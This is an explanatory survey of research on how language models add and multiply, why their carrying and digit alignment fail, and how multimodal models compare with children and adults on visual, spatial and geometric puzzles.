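Two kinds of mistake made up most of each model's errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with their digits lined up in the wrong columns. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. In a close-carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from a column that totals 10. Together, they made up 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while those of the other two were mostly misalignments.

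Many misalignments seem to come from how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. A 12-digit number becomes four full tokens, but a 13-digit number ends with a single-digit token. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, whereas a person has no reason to find 43-digit sums harder than 45-digit ones. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to split numbers in the same way, misaligned a sum, they most often shifted it by three places. Gemini and Gemma models use one token per digit and usually shifted by one place. They also made more misalignment errors overall, so larger tokens may help on balance, even if leftover digits at the end cause some errors.

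Close-carry errors looked more like random slips. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened in other columns. If a sum contains n close carries and nothing else goes wrong, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

About one column in five produces a close carry, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 20. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p = 0.01, its chance of a correct answer is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so it would get nearly one in five of these sums wrong.

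Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries. If slips are independent, the chance that a model gets exactly i carries correct before its first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. Gemma 3 27B's results followed this pattern closely. Other models fitted it less well, and several were less likely to slip on the last close carry than the formula predicts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the calculation. Its few remaining mistakes came when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

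### How far newer models have closed the gap

The best models now rarely fail at sums of the length that Bie and colleagues tested. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports a comparison from November on 220 addition and multiplication problems, with 20 at each length. The numbers had 10 to 1,000 digits in the addition problems and 2 to 20 digits in the multiplication problems. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, and its three mistakes were all in adding numbers of 300 or 1,000 digits.

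The formula for independent slips can be used to estimate the improvement. A sum of two 1,000-digit numbers has about 200 close carries, so a model that got one in a hundred of them wrong would answer only 13 percent of such sums correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on the 40 sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, which contained about 5,200 close carries in all. Even if all three errors came from close carries, it would have got only about one close carry in 1,700 wrong.

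Part of this gain may come from letting models write out their working. Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone, while the newer comparison set a token budget and at least one of its models also had a setting with written reasoning. An informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, gave 67 models seven products to calculate, five times each. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, although the largest product, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is well known and models may have memorised it. Amazon's smaller Nova 2 Lite got 10 right.

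The gap has therefore mostly closed for the strongest models, but their answers are still not guaranteed to be correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its correct ones, so a reader could not have picked them out. *Sketchpad* instead makes a small model work through a procedure in tiny steps that its designers can certify. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 of these steps. The system got all 220 problems right.

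### Adding from left to right

People who add on paper start with the units and carry to the left. Language models usually write an answer from left to right, so unless they work out the sum first, they must write the leading digit before they add the columns that may change it.

In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, so the answer starts with 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the units carry a 1, which raises the tens total to 10 and carries another 1 into the hundreds, making the answer 402. A model that computes each digit from only its own column and the next one to the right doesn't have enough information to choose between 3 and 4 for the first digit.

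*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that this one-digit lookahead explains models' errors in addition. Baeumel and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Two of them, Mistral and Gemma, write one digit at a time. For these two, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the other digits of a three-digit answer from the model's internal activity as it produced the first digit. The classifiers identified the units digit less than 24 percent of the time (chance is about 10 percent) and did notably better on the tens digit.

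The researchers also made sets of 100 sums for each pattern of carrying. Both models usually got the first digit right when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry, but they did poorly when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. Llama 3 writes three digits per token, so it produces a three-digit answer in one step. But on six-digit sums, its errors followed the same pattern at the boundary between tokens.

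The models' accuracy on the first digit is weaker evidence for one-digit lookahead than their results on sums chosen to test particular carries. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit would get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to the measured 94.6 to 98.0 percent. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases would score about 95 percent. Most of the measured scores are higher, so the models must have got many of the ambiguous cases right.

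Adding more numbers makes the problem worse. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so a column is ambiguous if its digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. The models got the first digit right less often when there were more numbers to add, roughly as we would expect if their lookahead is limited.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) shows that a transformer can look further ahead than this. An AI agent wrote new weights for addition directly into small Qwen2.5 models, without ordinary training. In all ten official sessions, the modified models correctly answered all 3,000 test sums, with numbers of up to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. A model fine-tuned on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers grew. The network could therefore hold a far better procedure for addition than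 training had found, so the difficulty lies in learning rather than in capacity.

The written procedure could also fail when the digits in each of several consecutive columns added up to 9. The number of columns it took varied by session, from five to eight. Random tests rarely expose this weakness, because even a run of five such columns has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at any given place.

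Another remedy is to have the model write the digits of its answer in reverse order, starting with the units. Earlier work found that transformers need fewer examples to learn addition this way, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) notes in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*.

### Numbers on a helix

Errors on long sums reveal little about how a model represents the numbers themselves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined these representations in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number was a single token, so the models could produce the whole answer in one step. The models got 77 to 98 percent of the sums right.

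When Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the models' internal activity for different numbers, they found that one part of it grew steadily with the number, while other parts repeated at regular intervals. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, on which each number is a step. The models' version has one line and four circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\right]$$

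Here T is the period of a circle, which is how far one has to count to get back to the same point. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 are all at the same angle, so this circle encodes the last digit. The matrix C translates the nine values into the model's activity.

To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on every circle, much as turning a clock's hand by five hours and then by four moves it nine hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 35 it works like this:

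| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Combined angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, the same as 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | It is 62, or 62 plus a multiple of 100 |

The line can show that the answer is nearer 62 than 162. If the model's activity were perfectly precise, the circle with period 100 would then be enough to identify the answer. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 62 into 61 or 63. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and 180° apart on the circle with period 2, which makes such mistakes easier to rule out. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason, and have preliminary evidence that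 GPT-J, one of the three models, would be much less accurate if it relied on the line alone.

They also tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the helix values for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer 86 percent as much as copying over the real activity did. Values from a curve with the same number of terms but no circles raised it only 37 percent as much. GPT-J's middle layers combined the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

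Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact calculation that combines the two helices. The helix explained less of what GPT-J did on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5. The helix for the answer mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, gives a different account of the same three models. It argues that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. As Bie and colleagues summarize it, each problem activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that together favour the right answer. For instance, one mechanism might favour even answers and another might favour answers between 60 and 70.

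The two accounts are partly compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to complete 80 percent of the sums, and that the most important ones responded periodically to the two numbers and their total. Viewed alone, a neuron that responds whenever the total is even looks like a heuristic, but it could also be responding to the circle with period 2. The accounts disagree about whether these neurons are part of an organised calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that would settle this, and they acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

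Neither account covers carrying from one token to the next, which is where long sums go wrong. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that classifiers could read carries from the activity of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Dalton then tried two methods of swapping activity between problems to change a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, where this should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5 percent of cases, and the other never did. According to Dalton, nobody has yet found a representation in a language model that changes an answer digit and its carry correctly while leaving the rest of the calculation intact.

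The fact that information can be read from a network's activity is weak evidence that the network has learned to compute it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez could read a number's remainder after division by 16 perfectly from a network with random weights. The input was written in base 8, so its last two digits already determined the remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the helix is stronger because they altered the model's activity and its answers changed as predicted.

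### Why training on answers fails for multiplication

Multiplication combines more digits than addition. Write two numbers as digits a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the units. To find digit cₖ of the product, add up all the digit products that belong in column k, together with the carry rₖ₋₁ from the column before:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

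For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth column is the sum of four products and a carry that depends on the six products in the earlier columns.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from random weights on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It saw only questions and answers, written units first so that digit order would not be an obstacle. The network got about 81 percent of the individual digits right but less than 1 percent of the whole answers. It learned the first two digits and the last one early, learned the third later, and never mastered the fourth through seventh. A 12-layer network did no better. Much larger networks may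 succeed, since earlier work cited in the paper reached 95 percent accuracy with a model of 2 billion weights.

The same small network got every test problem right after a different kind of training. At first, the training examples included the working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, then 360, then the running total of 408. After every pass through the data, the researchers removed a little more from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer were left. By then the network had learned to do the steps internally. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each column. It represented digits using patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, much like the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. The network that failed showed no obvious pattern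 of this kind.

Bai and colleagues then left out the written working and trained the network to predict the column total ĉₖ alongside each digit, which raised its accuracy to 99 percent. They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because it doesn't lead the network to connect distant digits, and that the extra target supplies the missing inductive bias.

In a reply titled *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't require such long-range connections, and that they come from writing the problem as a single line of digits. Wei worked in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1, and arranged the digit products in a grid with aᵢ × bⱼ in row i and column j. Products with the same place value then lie on the same diagonal. They can move along it into the first column one square at a time, while carries move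 down that column, so every step involves only neighbouring squares.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights to apply one such step to the whole grid, and ran it repeatedly until the grid stopped changing. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without error on the test problems. This is strong evidence that the procedure is simple and that a small network can learn it when each step is local.

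But Wei's network had an easier task than Bai and colleagues' transformer, because its grid already contained all the digit products and every training example showed the correct next step. Transformers given the same grid learned single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids, so the layout alone wasn't enough. Transformers therefore still have difficulty, but Wei's result suggests that it comes from the combination of layout, architecture and training rather than from multiplication itself.

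Teachers show children each step of long multiplication, and the columns on the page put related digits near each other. Few people would expect a child to discover the method from 80,800 products without the working, so the network's failure comes partly from the kind of data it received. But even with the working included, the network went through the 80,800 examples about 13 times, while a child who already knows the times tables needs only a few dozen examples.

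### How the number base changes the data needed

Gomezjurado Gonzalez measured how much the base in which numbers are written affects how hard a task is to learn. The task was one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. Transformers received n in a given base and output the result in the same base. For each base, the study estimated how many different training numbers a network needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new ones.

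| Base | Training numbers needed (two runs) | Can a carry depend on the carry before it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 417 and 402 | No |
| 12 | 1,764 and 1,638 | No |
| 24 | 2,047 and 2,003 | No |
| 16 | 5,115 and 5,812 | Yes |
| 8 | 5,934 and 6,523 | Yes |
| 2 | 7,451 and 7,207 | Yes |

The difference comes from how carries affect one another. To calculate 3n + 1, a network has to triple each digit and add an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, tripling a digit gives either a multiple of 6 or 3 more than one. Adding at most 2 never reaches the next multiple, so the incoming carry doesn't change the outgoing one. In base 8, tripling the digit 5 gives 15, which carries 1, but an incoming carry of 1 raises the total to 16, which carries 2. A change in the last digit can therefore affect digits all the way through the number.

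For example, tripling 170 and 173 and adding 1 gives 511 and 520. In base 6, these are 2211 and 2224, which differ only in the last two digits. In base 8, they are 777 and 1010, which differ in every column.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer examples, and tested the theory by replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1. Bases 10 and 20 then became the easy ones, as the theory implies for multiples of 5. Base 10 needed fewer than 500 training numbers, while the number needed for base 6 rose to about 10,000. The length of the numbers did not explain which bases were easier. The theory does not explain some differences, such as why base 6 needed so much less data than bases 12 and 24.

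With enough data, the networks reached almost perfect accuracy in every base in the main experiment. As with the antilocal artificial languages, the difference was in how fast they learned rather than whether they eventually succeeded. The function was the same in every base, and only the notation changed. A large difference in learning difficulty can therefore come from the format of the data, in which case we can infer little from it about whether a learner has a suitable concept of number.

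Changing the base would not remove the problem in ordinary addition. In any base b, a column passes its incoming carry along if its two digits add up to b − 1, which happens for one in b random pairs. In base 10 the digits must add up to 9, as the tens digits do in 147 + 255.

### Human errors and model errors

People, too, make more mistakes as numbers get larger. Adults are slower and less accurate on 8 × 7 than on 3 × 2, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. This is probably partly because people get more practice with small numbers. Children often start by counting and come to recall the answers after enough repetition. When adults get 7 × 8 wrong, they often give the answer to a neighbouring problem, such as 48 (6 × 8) or 63 (7 × 9). In longer sums, carrying slows people down and causes errors, especially when they have to keep other things in mind.

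Models show some of the same broad effects. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models had more trouble with larger numbers, even below 100. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured the size of a multiplication problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36. The models' accuracy fell as this measure rose, and was often close to zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. This happened with text, pictures and speech, although the models recognized the numbers almost perfectly. Newer models do far better. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes on products of 20-digit numbers, which score about 1,450.

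People also choose methods to suit the problem. They can work out 49 × 51 as 50² − 1, and 47 × 36 by splitting one number into tens and units. Balter and colleagues tested which method two Qwen models preferred by measuring how well the models predicted the opening words of different explanations. Both models favoured splitting numbers up. This is evidence about how they tend to start an explanation, but they may calculate the answer another way.

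Many human mistakes are also systematic. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that children often get subtraction wrong because they consistently follow a faulty rule, such as always taking the smaller digit from the larger. One-digit lookahead would be a comparable rule in a model, since it fails on a predictable set of sums. The independent slips that Bie and colleagues describe are more like an adult's lapses of attention. Such lapses add up for people too, so someone who made a mistake in one column out of a hundred would get only 37 percent of 100-digit sums right, even with pencil and paper.

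The comparison is hard to make more exact because Bie, Baeumel, Balter and their colleagues tested models but no people. Well-chosen sums could separate the possible explanations. Both 147 + 293 and 147 + 255 require two carries, so a person who works from the right should find them about equally hard. A model that looks one column ahead should find the first easy, because 4 + 9 guarantees a carry, but get the second wrong about half the time. Giving such pairs to people and models, with and without room for written working, would show whether carrying is difficult for both for the same reason.

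## Shapes, space and visual tasks that children can do

Long before children can add, they can follow a moving object with their eyes and tell shapes apart. By about four months, babies expect an object to keep existing when something hides it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke explains such early abilities with the theory of core knowledge, which holds that people are born with a few separate systems for representing objects, space, number and agents (beings that act on purpose), and that these systems don't depend on language.

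If Spelke is right, people start life with representations that a network has to learn from data, so we might expect what the two find easy to differ most in vision. Most of the recent evidence comes from multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures and often video.

Early results fitted this expectation. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPACE, a set of tests adapted from research on people and animals. In some, models had to learn the layout of a place from a walk through it. In others, they had to reason about the shapes and arrangement of objects. The best models of 2024 scored near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. Those models are long out of date, but newer tests showed the same pattern at the start of 2026.

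### A test made of children's puzzles

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe BabyVision, a benchmark of 388 picture questions that require almost no knowledge, in *Baby Vision*. They based its 22 types of question on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. Eight types depend on fine detail, such as finding the shadow that matches an object. Five involve following lines and paths, five involve three-dimensional space, and four involve patterns. Annotators wrote a solution to every question, and two experts had to agree on the answer.

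The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7 percent of the questions right. GPT-5.2 got 34.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2 percent, while 16 adults averaged 94.1 percent. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. This comparison exaggerates the contrast a little, because some MMMU questions can be answered without seeing the pictures. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, models could score 42.9 percent with the pictures removed.

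The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than the six-year-olds. That is a difference of four questions, so these comparisons by age are rough. Children also did better than the models on the simple visual tasks in KidVis, another benchmark from early 2026. Six- and seven-year-olds averaged about 95, while GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged about 67.

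The size of these gaps depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions, since a test built from puzzles that children can do favours children. Some of the children may also have practised similar puzzles, which appear in textbooks. The models' failures are real, but an average over such questions can't show how much harder vision is for models in general.

Of the 22 types of question, adults did worst on working out how a cube unfolds (77.8 percent) and finding two identical figures among similar ones (80 percent). They made no mistakes counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, including hidden ones, but no model got more than 20.5 percent of those questions right. Across all the types, the correlation between the adults' scores and Gemini 3 Pro's works out at about 0.39. That is weak, but adults were so close to perfect on most types that there was little variation to match.

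### Following a line through its crossings

In most multimodal models, a separate vision network divides the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The language model receives these lists in the same form as text tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that models fail at simple visual tasks because this process compresses the picture into something like words. Words can describe a shape as having a bump on its left side, but they can't give its exact outline.

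One example is a puzzle in which three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line as going left, curving down, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin, but the line leads to the blue bin. The model had swapped the cup's line with the apple core's, although it got the newspaper right. A description like "curves down" can fit both of the lines that leave a crossing, so a model that works from descriptions can easily follow the wrong one.

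Suppose two lines cross n times, and a model switches to the wrong line at each crossing with probability p. It ends at the right place if it has switched an even number of times, since a second mistake undoes the first. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1+(1-2p)^n}{2}$$

If the chance of error at each crossing is p = 0.1, the model is right 90 percent of the time after one crossing, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten, which is barely better than chance. As with carrying in long sums, a small error rate at each step makes the final answer unreliable over many steps.

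People also trace lines step by step. In experiments from the 1980s, Pierre Jolicoeur, Shimon Ullman and Marilyn Mackay found that people took longer to decide whether two marks were on the same curve when the marks were further apart along it. But a long line mostly slows people down rather than causing mistakes. If Chen and colleagues are right, a model should find a long line without crossings easy and a short line with many crossings hard. Their scores don't separate the effect of length from the effect of crossings. But Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3 percent on one type of line question and 13.2 percent on another, so it is too broad to say that models can't trace lines.

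It is also unclear where the models lose the detail. If the problem were only that they have to answer in words, they should do better when they can draw. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could mark the answer on the picture, for instance by tracing the route through a maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 percent right, and all three generators scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. Drawing didn't help with the tasks that seem hardest to put into words. The generators may have lost the detail earlier, when they processed the picture.

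*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures, then tried to read the answers directly from the models' own vision networks. The vision networks did far better than the whole models, which fell to near chance. The models' representations of the pictures contained the information needed for the right answer, and it was still available throughout the model, but the language part made poor use of it.

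This is stronger evidence about representation than Gemini 3 Pro's explanation of its route, because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. But Fu and colleagues studied different tasks and older, open models, and a vision network could keep enough detail to judge depth yet still lose the path of a thin line.

Training on similar puzzles helped only a little at first. Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 questions in the same way and used them to train a Qwen model with 8 billion weights through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. The model's score rose by a few points from 13.1 percent, but it hardly improved at following lines, possibly because such training mostly improves how a model reasons in words.

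### How quickly the scores rose

Within seven months of these results, the best models had almost caught up with adults on BabyVision, at least when they could write and run code. Two Chinese developers, Qwen and Kimi (2026), published most of the scores in this table, which gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – |
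| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5 |
| Adults | 94.1 | – |

A model can use code to crop and enlarge part of a picture. It can also write a program that follows a line from one pixel to the next by matching its colour, or one that searches a maze for an open route. Such a program solves the puzzle without the model having to see the whole line. Scores with code therefore measure which tasks the system can do, but they are weak evidence of how it represents what it sees. Code helps on other visual tests too. On ZeroBench, a set of hard visual questions, Kimi reports that Claude Fable 5, given five attempts at each question, solved 23 percent without Python and 46 percent with it.

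The scores without code are better evidence about vision. They rose from 28.9 percent for Qwen3.6-27B to 65.7 percent for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, which also has 27 billion weights. A network of this size can evidently learn much of what the earlier model lacked, so most of that model's failures came from its training. A small model's failures at long addition also came mostly from its training, since a program written directly into its weights worked far better than anything it had learned.

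Qwen doesn't say how many visual puzzles the newer model was trained on, so we can't tell how hard they were for it to learn. BabyVision has been public since January 2026, and anyone can make more puzzles like its tangled lines and mazes. If a developer had trained a model on a million of them, a high score would show that the task is learnable, but not that the model sees as a child does. On Kimi's own test of basic perception, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7 percent, Kimi K3 58.5 and Claude Fable 5 57.2. Kimi gives no human score for this test, so it isn't clear how far behind people the models are.

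### What a scene implies

A picture also contains evidence about things it doesn't show. People can see at a glance that a car won't fit into a parking space, or guess why someone has stopped running after a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions of this kind, 288 about still pictures and 234 about videos. The questions required no special knowledge. Models answered in their own words, and an answer counted as right only if it met every criterion written for that question.

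In these results, published in October 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent, while twenty people scored 93.1 percent. When the researchers removed the picture or video, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6 percent, so it could guess hardly any of the answers from the text alone. The people reported doubt on 63 of the questions but still got 85.7 percent of those right.

As with BabyVision, the choice of questions favours people. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and Guo and colleagues kept only those on which independent reviewers agreed unanimously. This gives each question a clear answer, but it also removes the scenes that people interpret differently, so people are almost bound to score highly.

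Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53 percent, the model had misjudged something visible, such as the size of an object or the direction it was facing. In 41 percent, it had failed to infer something the picture didn't show, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Only 5 percent were errors in reasoning from correct premises. If this sorting is accurate, many of the errors are weak evidence about whether the model has the relevant concept. A model that overlooks a toddler near the top of a staircase may still understand that stairs are dangerous for toddlers.

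When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. This resembles Hacohen and colleagues' finding that differently initialised networks get the same photographs right and wrong. The shared mistakes may come from companies using similar training data, so they don't show that every capable system would make them.

Social understanding was the weakest of the four domains for 21 of the 25 models. It was also the hardest for people, if only just. These are the percentages of right answers:

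| Domain | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time and causes (what happened before, or will happen next) | 97.0 | 58.2 |
| Physical space (what fits, what is hidden, what someone can reach) | 94.9 | 53.6 |
| Abstract patterns and consequences | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Social understanding (intentions, beliefs, roles) | 89.1 | 46.1 |

Questions about time and causes were easiest for both people and GPT-6 Astra, and social questions were hardest for both. The gap between them was widest on social questions, at 43 points, but it was almost as wide on physical space, at 41. Social questions stood out more in the average over all 25 models, which was 24.4 percent right, compared with 34.1 percent in the other domains. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to make moral judgements about real scenes, because the model first has to see who is doing what to whom.

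Guo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning and tools such as image manipulation bring only modest gains on these questions. By contrast, more reasoning closed most of the gap between GPT-5's scores on garden-path sentences, which mislead readers, and its scores on other sentences. A model can reread a sentence as it reasons, but thinking longer can't recover a visual detail that the model never registered.

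New generations of models have brought much larger gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 30.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6 percent. Scores for OpenAI's Sol models rose from 30 percent with GPT-5.6 to 31.2 percent with GPT-6 and 46.6 percent with GPT-6.1. Given that pace, the present gap reflects how models were trained up to 2026 more than any lasting limit.

### Geometry that vision networks and children find easy

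Some networks that learn only from pictures match children better than chat models do. The evidence comes from a test that Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Spelke published in 2006. Each item shows six simple figures. Five share a geometric property, such as parallel lines or a right angle, and the sixth lacks it. The test covers 43 concepts in seven classes, including closed shapes, symmetry, distances and rotations.

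Dehaene and colleagues gave this test to the Mundurukú, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, many of whom had little or no schooling. The participants picked the odd figure about two-thirds of the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. They had most trouble with geometrical transformations, such as recognising that one triangle is the mirror image of another. The researchers took this as evidence that people have a core knowledge of geometry that doesn't require schooling or words for maps and shapes.

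In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025), Wang and Varma tested three kinds of network on the 43 concepts. Vision transformers, which learn only from pictures, did best. They were more accurate than young children, and the same classes of concept were easy and hard for them. Models that also learn from language were less accurate, and their order of difficulty was less like the children's.

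Wang and Varma argue that children could learn these concepts from everyday visual experience instead of being born with them. Their networks had no inborn geometry, so the result shows that pictures contain enough information to learn a good deal of it, but not that children learn it that way. The networks also learned from photographs full of buildings and manufactured objects, which have many more straight edges and right angles than a Mundurukú village. And with only seven classes, two learners could agree on their order without representing triangles in the same way.

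In Demircan and colleagues' category-learning experiment, by contrast, networks trained on captions predicted people's choices best. The two results are compatible, because captions often mention properties such as "metallic", which the categories in that experiment depended on, but rarely mention that two lines are parallel. Training on captions may therefore bring a network's representations closer to people's for some concepts and further away for others.

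Some of the difference between the geometry results and BabyVision could also come from the format of the tests. Researchers can test a vision network on an odd-one-out question by measuring which of the six pictures produces internal activity least like the rest. A chat model, however, usually has to understand an instruction and put its answer into words. The format would matter more if language models make poor use of what their vision networks encode.

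A broader study compared over 200 networks with macaques, adults and children in the United States, and the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of the US adults, but similarities in the internal representations remained. This again suggests that a model can represent pictures in a partly human way and still choose differently. Adults with a US education are also only one of several possible human standards, and a network that disagrees with them may be closer to young children or to people without much schooling.

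### Still pictures, moving children

Children's visual experience differs from that of vision networks in kind as much as in amount. Most vision networks learn from still pictures that people took, selected and often captioned. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, and a caption names it. A photograph of a tangle of cables might be captioned "messy desk", and a network could learn to match the two without learning which plug belongs to which cable. Children see a continuous stream of images, and they can affect what they see. They see the same cup from many sides as they turn it, and they pull on a cable to find out what moves.

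Learning about space may require acting on the world as well as seeing it. In a small 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein placed pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements turned a basket carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked later judged depth normally, but the ones that rode did not. This result may not apply to children.

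A network can get some of the missing experience without acting. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks that had learned to predict spatial information, such as depth and where the camera had been, from sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different positions. The networks were as accurate as people on an established test of three-dimensional shape perception, with no training on that test. Their responses also predicted which items people got wrong and which took people longer.

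This is some of the best evidence that the mismatch in spatial vision comes partly from the kind of data networks are trained on. People get similar information whenever they walk around an object. However, the networks still learned from far more scenes than a child visits. The result also covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't show how they would do on mazes or block counting.

Video from cameras that children wear on their heads is a closer match to children's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of such video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with the accompanying speech. The network learned to connect words with what was in view. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared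 with 25 percent for guessing.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, without the speech, and tested how useful the resulting representations were for tasks such as recognising objects. The best networks reached on average about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, although nothing in their training specified what an object was. Networks trained on two other children's videos gave very similar results.

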